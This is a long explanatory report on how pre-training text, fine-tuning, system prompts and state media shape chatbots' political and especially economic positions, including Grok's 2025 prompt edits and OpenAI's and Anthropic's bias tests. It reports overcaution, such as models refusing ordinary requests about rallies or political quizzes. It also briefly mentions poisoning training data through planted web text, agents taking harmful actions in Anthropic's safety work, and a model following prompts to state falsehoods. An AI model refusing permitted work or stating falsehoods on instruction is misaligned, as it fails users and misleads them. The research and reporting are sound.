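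The instruction data in Olmo 3's base training also makes its base model a poor guide to what models learn from web text. Pythia is a better guide, although it is also the model whose correlation might be zero. Its corpus, the Pile, dates from 2020, before chatbot transcripts spread across the web, and Pythia never went through post-training.

Little post-training data is political, but post-training can still change a model's political answers. A rule such as "acknowledge both sides" or a general preference for compassionate answers could carry over from medical or personal questions to questions about welfare. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between OLMo's positions and its post-training data, but they found relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in one dataset and 10 in the other, so the result doesn't rule out an effect.

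### Models with secret training data

Outside researchers can't repeat any of these measurements on GPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. The method requires a copy of the base model, the post-training examples and ratings, and a random sample of the training documents, and the companies publish none of these in full. Xu and colleagues note that many commercial developers don't disclose even the size or source of their training data.

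Publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal its training data. Anyone can download Gemma, but Xu and colleagues had to list its training data as unknown. For Llama 3, they used RedPajama, a public dataset that they treated as a reasonable stand-in. For Falcon 2 and Pythia, Ceron and colleagues compared only the base models with their pre-training data, because Pythia has no assistant version and Falcon 2's was trained partly on images.

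Because the open corpora are similar, it is reasonable to guess that the raw web text in secret ones leans the same way. The guess doesn't extend to the final training data, because developers filter the text, repeat parts of it and add to it. In the Post's audit, for example, GPT-5.5 supported higher taxes on the wealthy. Researchers looking for the source of that answer can sample the public web, but they can't sample the mixture that OpenAI made from it.

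## Experiments that change what a model is trained on

Pre-training the same model several times on different mixtures of text would show most clearly whether training text gives a model its economic positions. This is too expensive for large models, so researchers usually take an existing model, train it a little further on political text and measure what changes. But a few thousand documents added at the end of training may not have the same effect as those documents mixed into the trillions of tokens used in pre-training.

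### Early experiments

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Shangbin Feng and colleagues further trained two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text, producing a separate version for each: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and from Reddit. They gave every version the Political Compass Test, which scores economic and social positions from −10 to 10.

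RoBERTa's economic score changed by an average of 0.90 points (4.5% of the scale) after training on news and 0.61 points (3%) after training on Reddit. Its social score changed by 0.64 points after news and 1.60 after Reddit. The largest reported shift was also social, from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. The researchers suspect that news moved economic scores more because newspapers cover the economy, while Reddit users argue about culture. Training for longer and on more text did not make the model's scores extreme, and its economic scores stayed near the center.

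Training on right-leaning text did not always move a model's economic scores to the right. Feng and colleagues divided their training text into material from before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. RoBERTa scored further left on economics after training on the later right-leaning Reddit posts than after training on the earlier ones, and GPT-2 showed a similar pattern with right-leaning news. The researchers suggest that the models picked up anti-establishment views about the economy, which had spread on the American right. Republican writing is therefore a poor substitute for free-market writing as training data.

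In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) trained newer models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Their right-leaning data came from Truth Social, Trump's social network, and their left-leaning data from Democratic communities on Reddit. A larger model discarded posts that didn't express the intended ideology, then wrote a question for each remaining post, with the post as the answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning examples and 11,000 left-leaning ones. The larger model also wrote smaller sets of paired answers, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, for direct preference optimization. The training changed only a small set of added parameters and ran on a single graphics card.

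Both kinds of data moved the models in the intended direction. Agiza and colleagues plot the Political Compass scores but give no exact figure for the economic shift. In their other test, GPT-4 rated answers to questions about the Republican Party, Trump, Bernie Sanders and the model's own ideology. None of these questions was about an economic policy.

One sample answer appears, from its wording, to come from a left-trained version of Llama. It strongly agrees that controlling inflation is more important than controlling unemployment, which is usually the more conservative position, but the reasons it gives are stagnant wages and "a more equitable economy for everyone." In this case, at least, the model learned the left's vocabulary from its training but not the left's usual priorities.

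Kronlund-Drouault (2024), in *Propaganda is All You Need*, trained GPT-2 on Trotskyist writing and measured the distances between the model's internal representations of words. The distance between "fascism" and "capitalism" fell from 2,199 to 385, while the distance between "communism" and "authoritarianism" rose from 1,523 to 5,345. Kronlund-Drouault admits to cherry-picking these pairs and reports that unrelated words sometimes moved too. The experiment shows that the text changed the model, but without an economic score it can't show how far the model's answers about the economy moved.

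### English training, answers in five languages

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tested whether political training in English also changes a model's answers in German, French, Spanish and Italian. They took 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements from English-language party manifestos. To make a model left-leaning, they trained it to prefer agreeing with the left-leaning statements and disagreeing with the right-leaning ones. To make a model right-leaning, they reversed these preferences.

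They did this to Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, then tested both on the 239 voting-advice statements that Ceron and colleagues later used to compare models with their training data. On most issues, the models' positions shifted by about the same amount in all five languages. An exception was the welfare state, on which Llama's answers differed significantly between languages after right-leaning training. Training to the right had a much stronger effect than training to the left, probably because both models already leaned left and had more room to move right.

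A company that adjusts its chatbot's politics using English examples may therefore also change the chatbot's answers in Spanish or German. The experiment covered only widely used Western European languages, so the result might not hold for Chinese or Arabic.

The questionnaire probably exaggerates how much the models changed. Weeber and colleagues put the manifesto statements into the same question templates they used in the test, so the models had practiced the format. When they asked for opinionated summaries on topics such as privatization, nearly all the models still leaned left, including those trained to lean right. The right-trained models leaned left less than the others, so the training affected their writing but did not reverse its lean.

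### Chinese state media

These experiments show that political text can change a model when researchers select it and train on nothing else, but not that political text on the open web has already changed commercial chatbots. Waight, Yang and colleagues tried to show that it has, in the case of governments that control their media, in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026). Outsiders can't retrain GPT or Claude without the suspect text, so they combined six studies that each cover part of the process by which text on the web could affect the answers users see.

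The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from China's central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. They then compared five-word sequences to find matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from the web.

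About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

The second study looked for the same material in commercial models. The researchers chose 20-word phrases distinctive of state-coordinated media, gave models the first ten words of each and checked whether they completed the phrase. GPT and Claude models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web. The companies had therefore very likely trained on the state's text or copies of it.

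### What the state's text does to a model

The third study is the causal one. The researchers trained Llama 2 13B further on one of three sets of Chinese documents, then gave each version the same standard post-training in English:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics
- random web pages from CulturaX, excluding documents in the other two sets

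They asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and compared its answers with those of the original model. If the extra training had no effect, the new version should give the more favorable answer about 50% of the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, it did so almost 80% of the time.

This percentage shows how often an answer was more favorable, not by how much, but the published examples show large changes. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country, while the version trained on the same number of random web pages still called it an autocratic state.

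The random web pages also made the model somewhat more favorable to the government, though less than the scripted news did, so part of the effect comes from Chinese-language text in general. The scripted articles also had a larger effect than other state-controlled news, which is a more informative comparison because both sets cover the same events. The shift was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese. It remained after the English post-training, so ordinary assistant training does not necessarily remove a slant learned earlier.

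Waight and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in commercial models. They asked GPT-3.5 questions about China in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language and asked nine research assistants which answer was more favorable to the Chinese government. The research assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. On questions that were not about China, they chose it about half the time.

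With another language model as the judge, the figures for questions about China were 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The larger model in each family had the larger gap. The pattern also held in the fifth study, which used questions about Xi or the Communist Party that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

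### The comparison of 37 countries

For the last study, the researchers chose 37 countries, including Vietnam, Hungary and Denmark, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. They asked models about 134 questions per country, in the local language and in English, and a language model judged which answer was more favorable to the country's government or institutions.

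The local-language answer was more often the favorable one in countries with less press freedom. For countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the GPT models tended to be more critical in the local language. Results were similar when the comparison language was Chinese or Spanish instead of English.

Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. For example, their citizens may avoid criticizing the government online even where no official has written a script. A model would learn from that silence too, though this is arguably also an effect of state control. Another weakness is that GPT-4o judged the GPT models' answers and Claude Opus judged the Claude models' answers.

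Waight and colleagues concede that each of their six results has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence on training data fits all six best. Their argument is persuasive for China, where they found state-influenced text in a training set, found traces of it in commercial models and reproduced its effect in an experiment. For the 37 countries in the last study, which did not include China, the evidence is only a correlation.

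Most of the models in the published results are old, so Waight and colleagues repeated the phrase-completion test, the comparison of Chinese and English answers, and the 37-country study with the newest models available at publication. They report that the results held, and have put these replications on a companion website where readers can explore the answers. They also repeated the training experiment, but with Llama 3.1, which is no longer new.

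### Could the same thing happen with economics?

None of these questions was about taxes or unions, so the studies don't show that anyone has shifted a chatbot's economic positions through the web. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats its key phrases, and writes in a language that has little other text and few speakers elsewhere. The English-language debate about the minimum wage is far from meeting that last condition. Union federations and business lobbies publish plenty of free, consistently phrased material, but they compete with each other and with millions of other pages.

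Chatbots' answers about economic policy could be more vulnerable to government influence in smaller languages. If one government supplies much of the text about its own pension reform, a chatbot may repeat the official case for it. A smaller case study of official vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries suggests that health authorities can influence models in a similar way, which supports the idea that the mechanism isn't limited to propaganda.

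Governments also have the advantage that their text is free to collect. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted pages from state-funded or state-run media in FineWeb, a widely used collection of web text. This category includes independent broadcasters such as the BBC. Among the English pages they counted, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

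The recent part of that rise came mainly from independent outlets blocking the programs that collect web pages. The figures depend on which outlets count as controlled. The 2025 labels moved the American government's broadcasters, including Voice of America, into that group. With the 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%. State media of all kinds made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages, but 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages.

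Private actors could also try to influence models by planting text on the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that such text can reach training data.

### Reading state media at the time of the question

A government's articles can also influence a chatbot that was never trained on them, if the chatbot finds them in a search. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea. Each question asked, in English or a claimant's language, which country a territory belongs to. Before answering, the model received articles from the claimants' state media.

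Articles from one country's media shifted the answers toward that country's claims. The effect was strongest with English-language articles, which governments write for foreigners. Either these articles are more one-sided or English sources influence models more, and the experiment can't show which. When the model received articles from all the claimants together, its answers in different languages agreed more often.

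However, mixing sources did not make the answers more accurate by the study's measure, which is agreement with Wikipedia. Retrieving state media lowered accuracy in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in 2. Retrieving Wikipedia raised it in 7 of 8, though the measure favors Wikipedia. The four models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are well behind current ones.

A territorial dispute is an extreme case because the model must name one owner. A question about unions allows a mixed answer, so one-sided search results might cause the model to omit arguments rather than reverse its conclusion.

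### Does rewarding truth move models to the left?

Developers may also give a model a political lean while training it for something else. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Researchers used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. Three existing reward models trained on human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. That could simply reflect the politics of the people whose preferences were used.

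To remove the influence of the raters' politics, the researchers trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions that tempt people into common errors, and obvious facts written by language models. They tested each dataset with three sizes of the Pythia model, for 12 combinations. In 11 of them, the new reward model also scored the left-leaning statements higher, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

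The pattern on economic topics is much weaker. In the study's regression, a topic's overall lean is the sum of the general left-right effect and the effect specific to that topic. For the truth-trained models, the general effect is −0.050 and the effect for labor unions is −0.182, which gives −0.23. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher:

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on truth |
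|---|---|---|
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Healthcare | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| Income inequality | −0.38 | −0.07 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The two columns use different reward scales, so only numbers within the same column can be compared. Truth training produced a clear left lean on unions and almost none on the minimum wage, healthcare or taxes. Both groups of reward models slightly preferred right-leaning statements about taxation. These results fall well short of showing that truthful chatbots must favor left-wing economics.

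### Rival explanations

Political content in the truth datasets might have caused the lean, so Fulay and colleagues searched for it and removed what they found before training. It made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the lean still appeared after they removed it.

The researchers also tested whether writing style could explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain more words like "not," a model could learn to penalize those words and appear to have a political preference. They trained a very simple model that uses only short runs of words. It showed a similar lean on the facts written by language models, so style may explain the result for that dataset. It did not show a similar lean on the other three datasets.

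The cause could instead be pre-training, in which Pythia learned from a large body of web text and books before anyone trained it to recognize truth. If careful, factual writing in that text tends to come from people who also favor unions, training the model to reward factual writing may also raise the scores it gives to pro-union statements. The political statements could also be the cause, since GPT-3.5 wrote both sides and may have made better arguments for one of them.

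*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues more broadly that aligning a model with human values makes a left lean unavoidable. The result on taxes is hard to reconcile with a strong version of that claim, at least for economics.

A good next test would be to reverse the labels and train a model to prefer false statements. If learning to prefer truth causes the leftward lean, this model should move to the right. If it also moves left, the cause is more likely something in the base model or in the political statements. No direct retest of the original finding appears to have been published, and the largest Pythia model in the experiment has 6.9 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

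### How far a narrow change spreads

Training a model on one political subject can change its answers on others. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Kai Chen and colleagues found that even a small number of ideologically biased example answers shifted a model's positions on topics the examples did not cover. A developer who corrects a chatbot's answers about immigration might therefore unintentionally change its answers about welfare.

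Recent work on safety training suggests that the effects of training do not reliably spread to other situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Anthropic describes its attempts to stop its models from taking harmful actions when working as agents. Training on cases similar to the test reduced bad behavior on the test but not in separate audits. The company calls such training risky because it makes problems harder to detect without fixing most of them.

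The same could happen with economic slant. A developer who trained a chatbot on items like those in the Political Compass could give it a centrist score while its essays about taxes still leaned left. Auditors who used only the quiz would wrongly conclude that the slant was gone.

Anthropic had more success when it trained models to explain why some actions are better than others, or trained them on documents about the principles Claude should follow. Even fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably helped, although they did not resemble the tests. Anthropic did not test political balance in these experiments, but teaching a model the reasons for treating economic arguments fairly might similarly work better than showing it a balanced answer about unions.

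Earlier training documents can also change what a model learns from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values, then on example answers. Two models trained on identical answers could adopt different values, depending on the documents. If this holds for economics, the same post-training ratings could push two base models in different directions, so it may be wrong to ask whether pre-training or post-training caused a chatbot's lean.

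OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* suggests that the effects of training a model on particular documents can be narrow and may not last. A model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs behaved worse in situations close to those documents. The effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems, and it did not appear in more realistic tests of chat and agent behavior. The slant in the Chinese state-media experiment did survive post-training, but that experiment used an older model and a simpler kind of post-training.

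Anthropic concluded from its experiments that showing a model examples of the desired behavior is often not enough. An economic version of those experiments would train a model to give balanced answers about unions, then check whether its answers about rent control, op-eds on taxes and voting advice are balanced too.

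## Cases of companies and governments changing what models say

Companies constantly change their chatbots without publishing controlled comparisons of the old and new versions, so outsiders rely on published instructions, corporate documents and tests by journalists. Documented cases can prove that a change is possible and sometimes show how it works. They can't show how large a typical change is, because the public mostly hears about changes that went wrong or that a company wanted to advertise. An edit that made a chatbot slightly less friendly to unions, for example, would probably go unreported.

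### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on Musk's social network X. In mid-May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or video games. According to Newsday (2025), the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the response, because chatbot answers normally vary and Grok's kept making nearly identical points.

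xAI blamed an employee for an "unauthorized modification" at 3:15 a.m. that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised stricter reviews and published Grok's system prompt, which told it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." In February, xAI had blamed another employee for an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

xAI authorized that summer's changes to Grok. In June, after Grok answered that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By July 6, Grok's system prompt included an instruction to give "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. On July 8, Fortune reported that Grok had told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and had cited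 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Grok also praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." xAI apologized and withdrew the instruction, issued new ones on July 11, and restored the old prompt on July 15.

### What the instructions changed

The New York Times measured the effect of these edits with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. Reporters asked Grok the questions through its API, using the system prompts xAI had used on different dates to recreate older versions of the chatbot. By July 11, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about the government or the economy.

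FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that about a third of the answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, moved to the left. That means at least 21 answers moved right and about 14 moved left, so an average would have hidden much of the change. These counts don't show how far any answer moved.

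According to Brookings, fine-tuning (further training) most likely caused Grok's shift. But the Times's reporters recreated the shift by swapping system prompts, which suggests that these instructions caused it instead. They also tested "Unprompted Grok", a business version that runs without these instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

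None of the instructions quoted in these reports mentions taxes or regulation, so it is unclear why economic answers moved right while many social answers moved left. Telling a model to distrust authority may bring out a libertarian persona, opposed to both business regulation and limits on abortion. Grok's answer about the number of genders fits this explanation less well, because it changed from "potentially infinite" on July 8 to only two on July 11. Researchers could test the explanation by removing one sentence of the system prompt at a time and repeating the questions.

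### The limits of steering

A year later, in the Washington Post's audit of June 2026, Grok leaned left more often than right. This doesn't prove that xAI's steering had stopped working, because the Post also used the API, where the instructions for X may not apply, and xAI had released newer models since. The Brookings test in late 2025 better reflects what users saw, because it used the paid chat version. By then, xAI had moved some of Grok's answers without making it consistently conservative. Grok had shifted right on the Political Compass since an earlier test but still came out as liberal on Pew's quiz.

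Changing a single answer is much easier. In July 2025, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and Grok replied "misinformation and disinformation." Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. Brookings reports that the version released the next day named low birth rates instead. But fixing one answer may not change the answers to other questions, and people can ask about the economy in many ways.

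Changing a chatbot's sources may accomplish even less. Truth Search, which scored as liberal despite its conservative sources, relies on the search company Perplexity. When Brookings asked whether the government should fund public broadcasting, the chatbot's citations included articles about the Chinese Communist Party and Trump at the United Nations. Articles that have little to do with the question are unlikely to have shaped the answer. By contrast, Arya, which Gab seems to have fine-tuned to be conservative, rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20, while nearly all the other chatbots rated both parties 50 or declined to answer.

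Instructions can also make a chatbot more balanced. In the study in which Americans judged the slant of 24 models, a small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral, and more users trusted the answers, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

How readily a model follows such instructions depends on its training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 followed system prompts to state falsehoods more often than recent Claude models did, when the falsehoods seemed to do little harm. Businesses using Claude through the API can also configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. A union federation and an employers' lobby could therefore offer the public the same model with opposite economic positions.

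### How OpenAI measures political bias

Developers who want to avoid a slant need a definition of balance. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. There are five on each of 100 topics, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal version through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative version. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

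- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side when several are legitimate and the user did not ask for just one
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

Among older models, the worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. An angry question about bosses who crush unions might therefore get a more slanted answer than one about corrupt union leaders, although the published result combines all topics.

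OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. This figure depends heavily on how rarely people discuss politics with ChatGPT, as the company acknowledges. If 0.2% of all responses were political, a rate of 0.01% overall would mean that 5% of the political ones were biased. OpenAI does not say what score counts as a sign of bias, but the cutoff must be above zero, because even the reference answers it wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

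The test covers only text responses in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. Its results are hard to reconcile with the Post's audit, in which most of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. OpenAI's definition would usually count that as a fault. But the two results don't directly contradict each other, because the Post tested a later model and limited answers to 30 words.

### How Anthropic measures it

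Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that compares a model's answers to 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair come from opposing political perspectives. For example, one might ask for help defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for help defending the Republicans'. A pair counts as even-handed if the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The test also measures how often the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

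| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic considers the differences among the top four too small to matter. The test also ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Claude's prompt included instructions on even-handedness, which Anthropic has found can make a substantial difference. GPT-5's 89% may therefore understate how even-handed ChatGPT was for ordinary users.

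Anthropic's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers, including those from competitors' models. As a check, the company had GPT-5 grade a subsample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked, and a grader that does this will give higher scores to models that politely evade requests.

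These scores are for models that companies have since replaced. The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 again includes an evaluation of political even-handedness.

Brookings criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for a lack of transparency, which makes it hard to know whether developers can game the tests. The criticism fits OpenAI better, because Anthropic published its dataset and its instructions to the graders. Neither company's overall score isolates economic issues. The character traits that Anthropic published as examples of Claude's training also mostly concern cultural subjects, including abortion, gun control, immigration and traditional values, and none mentions taxes, unions or markets.

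### The same chatbot under two definitions

The two tests would often disagree about a chatbot's answers on unions:

| What the chatbot does | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "Are unions good for workers?" with only the benefits | Fault: one-sided coverage | Not directly tested, because each request comes from one side |
| Gives both sides, then adds "I think unions are good" | Fault: personal opinion | Not directly tested, for the same reason |
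| Writes a strong pro-union essay on request, with no counterarguments | No fault, because the user asked for one side | No fault if its anti-union essay is as good, but a lower score for acknowledging opposing views |
| Writes a full essay for unions, but only a few bullet points when asked for the case against them | Possibly no fault in either answer alone | Low even-handedness |
| Refuses to discuss unions | Fault: refusal | Counts as a refusal |

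A chatbot that always sided with unions when asked a neutral question could do well on Anthropic's test if it also wrote good anti-union essays. It could do well on OpenAI's test while writing noticeably worse essays against unions than for them, but a developer that used both tests would catch both problems.

Gemini's results show how much the task matters. It had the highest score on Anthropic's test but refused to answer any of the quiz questions in the Brookings study. A model can decline to pick a side and still help people on both sides argue their case.

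Neither set of criteria includes accuracy, although both companies say they want their models to be accurate. This matters most where research supports one side better than the other. If one user asks for evidence that a minimum wage reduces employment and another asks for evidence that it doesn't, the model may have to exaggerate one case or understate the other to make its answers equally strong.

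### Removing one-sided text

Developers can also try to prevent a slant by choosing what a model learns from. Tilde, a Latvian company, removed part of the Russian text before training a model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) explains that Russian law suppresses one side of some debates. Publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can be punished with up to 15 years in prison, and the law also restricts speech about LGBT rights. Russian web pages on these subjects therefore do not accurately reflect what Russian speakers think.

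The developers began by blocking websites that spread propaganda, including state media outlets that EU law bans. They still found a lot of anti-Ukrainian material, so they used software to sort the remaining Russian documents into 200 groups by which words tend to occur together. They deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, or roughly 4 billion tokens if the documents were of average length.

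The filter selected text by subject, so it would have removed essays both for and against the war. The developers admit that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from internet forums. A filter that removes writing on history could also remove debates about Soviet planning or the privatizations of the 1990s, which would affect what the model learns about economics in Russian.

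Nobody knows whether the filter changed the model's political leaning. Tilde ran no test for political bias, partly because no suitable test exists for most of its languages, and training a second model without the filter would have cost too much. The training experiment with scripted Chinese news gives some reason to expect an effect, but removing articles from a large set of training data may not have the opposite effect of adding them at the end of training.

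A less drastic approach would be to remove repetition. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Esade Business School told the Associated Press that developers could avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices. That would reduce a government's influence without deleting its side of the debate, and would also reduce the influence of any lobby group that spread the same paragraph about taxes across hundreds of websites.

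### The American order on "woke AI"

Governments can pressure AI developers through what they buy as well as through laws. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," meant to limit federal purchases to language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality." Brookings criticizes the order's broad definition of ideological bias, which includes concepts such as "transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism."

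The passage that Brookings quotes covers social subjects and doesn't mention taxes, welfare or unions. A company could address everything in it and still sell the government a chatbot that leaned left or right on economics.

The order's effect on chatbots is hard to establish. A few months after it was issued, Brookings found no evidence that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had become more conservative in response to the changed politics in Washington. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, refused to answer the quiz questions much more often than Claude Sonnet 4, which had regularly answered them. Brookings suspects that Anthropic added safeguards, but the timing isn't enough to show why.

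Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's November publication of even-handedness scores to the administration's campaign against "woke AI." The campaign may have influenced the timing, but it can't explain the whole effort, because Anthropic had been training Claude on traits related to political balance since early 2024 and reporting tests for political bias since February 2025, months before the order.

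### Chinese rules and requests for collective action

Chinese rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models' refusals follow the logic of Chinese censorship. Earlier research had found that Chinese censors often tolerate criticism of the government but suppress posts that could help people organize.

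Liu and colleagues gave the same model the same request several times, changing only whether the activity described took place in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when it took place in China. General caution can't explain that difference, because the activity was the same in every setting. Comparing Chinese models with American ones would not rule out other explanations, because they also differ in training data and design, and the overall difference in refusals depended on which models the researchers included.

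In another experiment, the researchers varied whether a request would help people act together and whether it favored the government. The first factor affected refusals more. Chinese-developed models often refused to help with peaceful rallies even when the rallies supported the government. They also refused some requests that merely criticized the government, although they could distinguish criticism from organizing when asked. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers risk more by allowing forbidden content than by blocking harmless content.

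This finding matters for economic issues because unions depend on collective action. A chatbot that explains the benefits of unions could still refuse to help workers plan a lawful strike. If the pattern extends to labor disputes, a Chinese-developed model would be more likely to refuse to help plan a strike at a factory in Shenzhen than at one in Ohio. An audit that only asks for the model's opinion of unions would miss this.

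Such restrictions may also spread abroad, because the difference between Chinese and foreign settings appeared even in models with public weights, which other companies can build into their own products. However, the experiments can't show whether the refusals come from the weights or from software around the model. The models that refused most often were also not the hardest to manipulate into answering.

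### Refusals by American models

American models also refuse some political requests more than others. In July 2026 the Meta Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, published a study of ten commercial models, including ones from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Meta Oversight Board study* (Tang, 2026) reports that the board, acting as a user in Australia, made seven kinds of requests in English, such as writing a critical pamphlet or a limerick, or giving reasons to join a protest.

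Overall, the models were much more likely to criticize the authorities in countries such as Chile, Japan and the United States than in countries that punish criticism of them, including Cambodia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Claude wrote pamphlets against Trump and King Charles III but declined to write them against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader.

The board could not determine the cause. It suggested that the models may have absorbed biases from their training data, or that companies may have weighed their legal risks. A company could also have trained its model to be careful about content that might endanger someone, without considering that the user was in Australia. Interviewing developers or seeing their training instructions would help distinguish these explanations, but asking the finished chatbots more questions probably would not.

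The finding also shows a gap in the companies' own tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3% of requests in Anthropic's evaluation, but that evaluation dealt mainly with American politics. A chatbot that rarely refuses requests about American health policy may still refuse to help someone in Brisbane write a leaflet about working conditions in Saudi Arabia.

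## Persuasion experiments with chatbots told to argue a side

A chatbot's operator can instruct it to argue either side of a wage dispute. Chatbots given such instructions in experiments probably influence people more than chatbots that nobody has asked to persuade.

### How researchers calculate the effect

In most of these experiments, participants rate a statement such as "the federal minimum wage should be $15 an hour" from 0 to 100, talk with a chatbot, and then rate the statement again. Researchers randomly assign each participant either a chatbot that argues against the statement or a placebo chatbot that discusses something like gardening.

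Suppose both groups start at an average of 60, the persuasion group ends at 50, and the placebo group ends at 58. The persuasion group fell by 10 points, but the placebo group fell by 2 without hearing any argument, so the effect is 58 − 50 = 8 points. The placebo group's average can fall because, for example, people who give an unusually high rating the first time tend to give a more ordinary one the second time.

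The groups may also start at slightly different averages by chance. Researchers usually correct for this with a regression:

second rating = constant + *b* × (first rating) + effect × (1 for the persuasion chat, 0 for the placebo)

If the persuasion group starts 2 points higher and *b* is 0.9, the formula predicts a second rating 1.8 points higher even without persuasion and excludes that difference from the estimated effect.

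### What makes a chatbot persuasive

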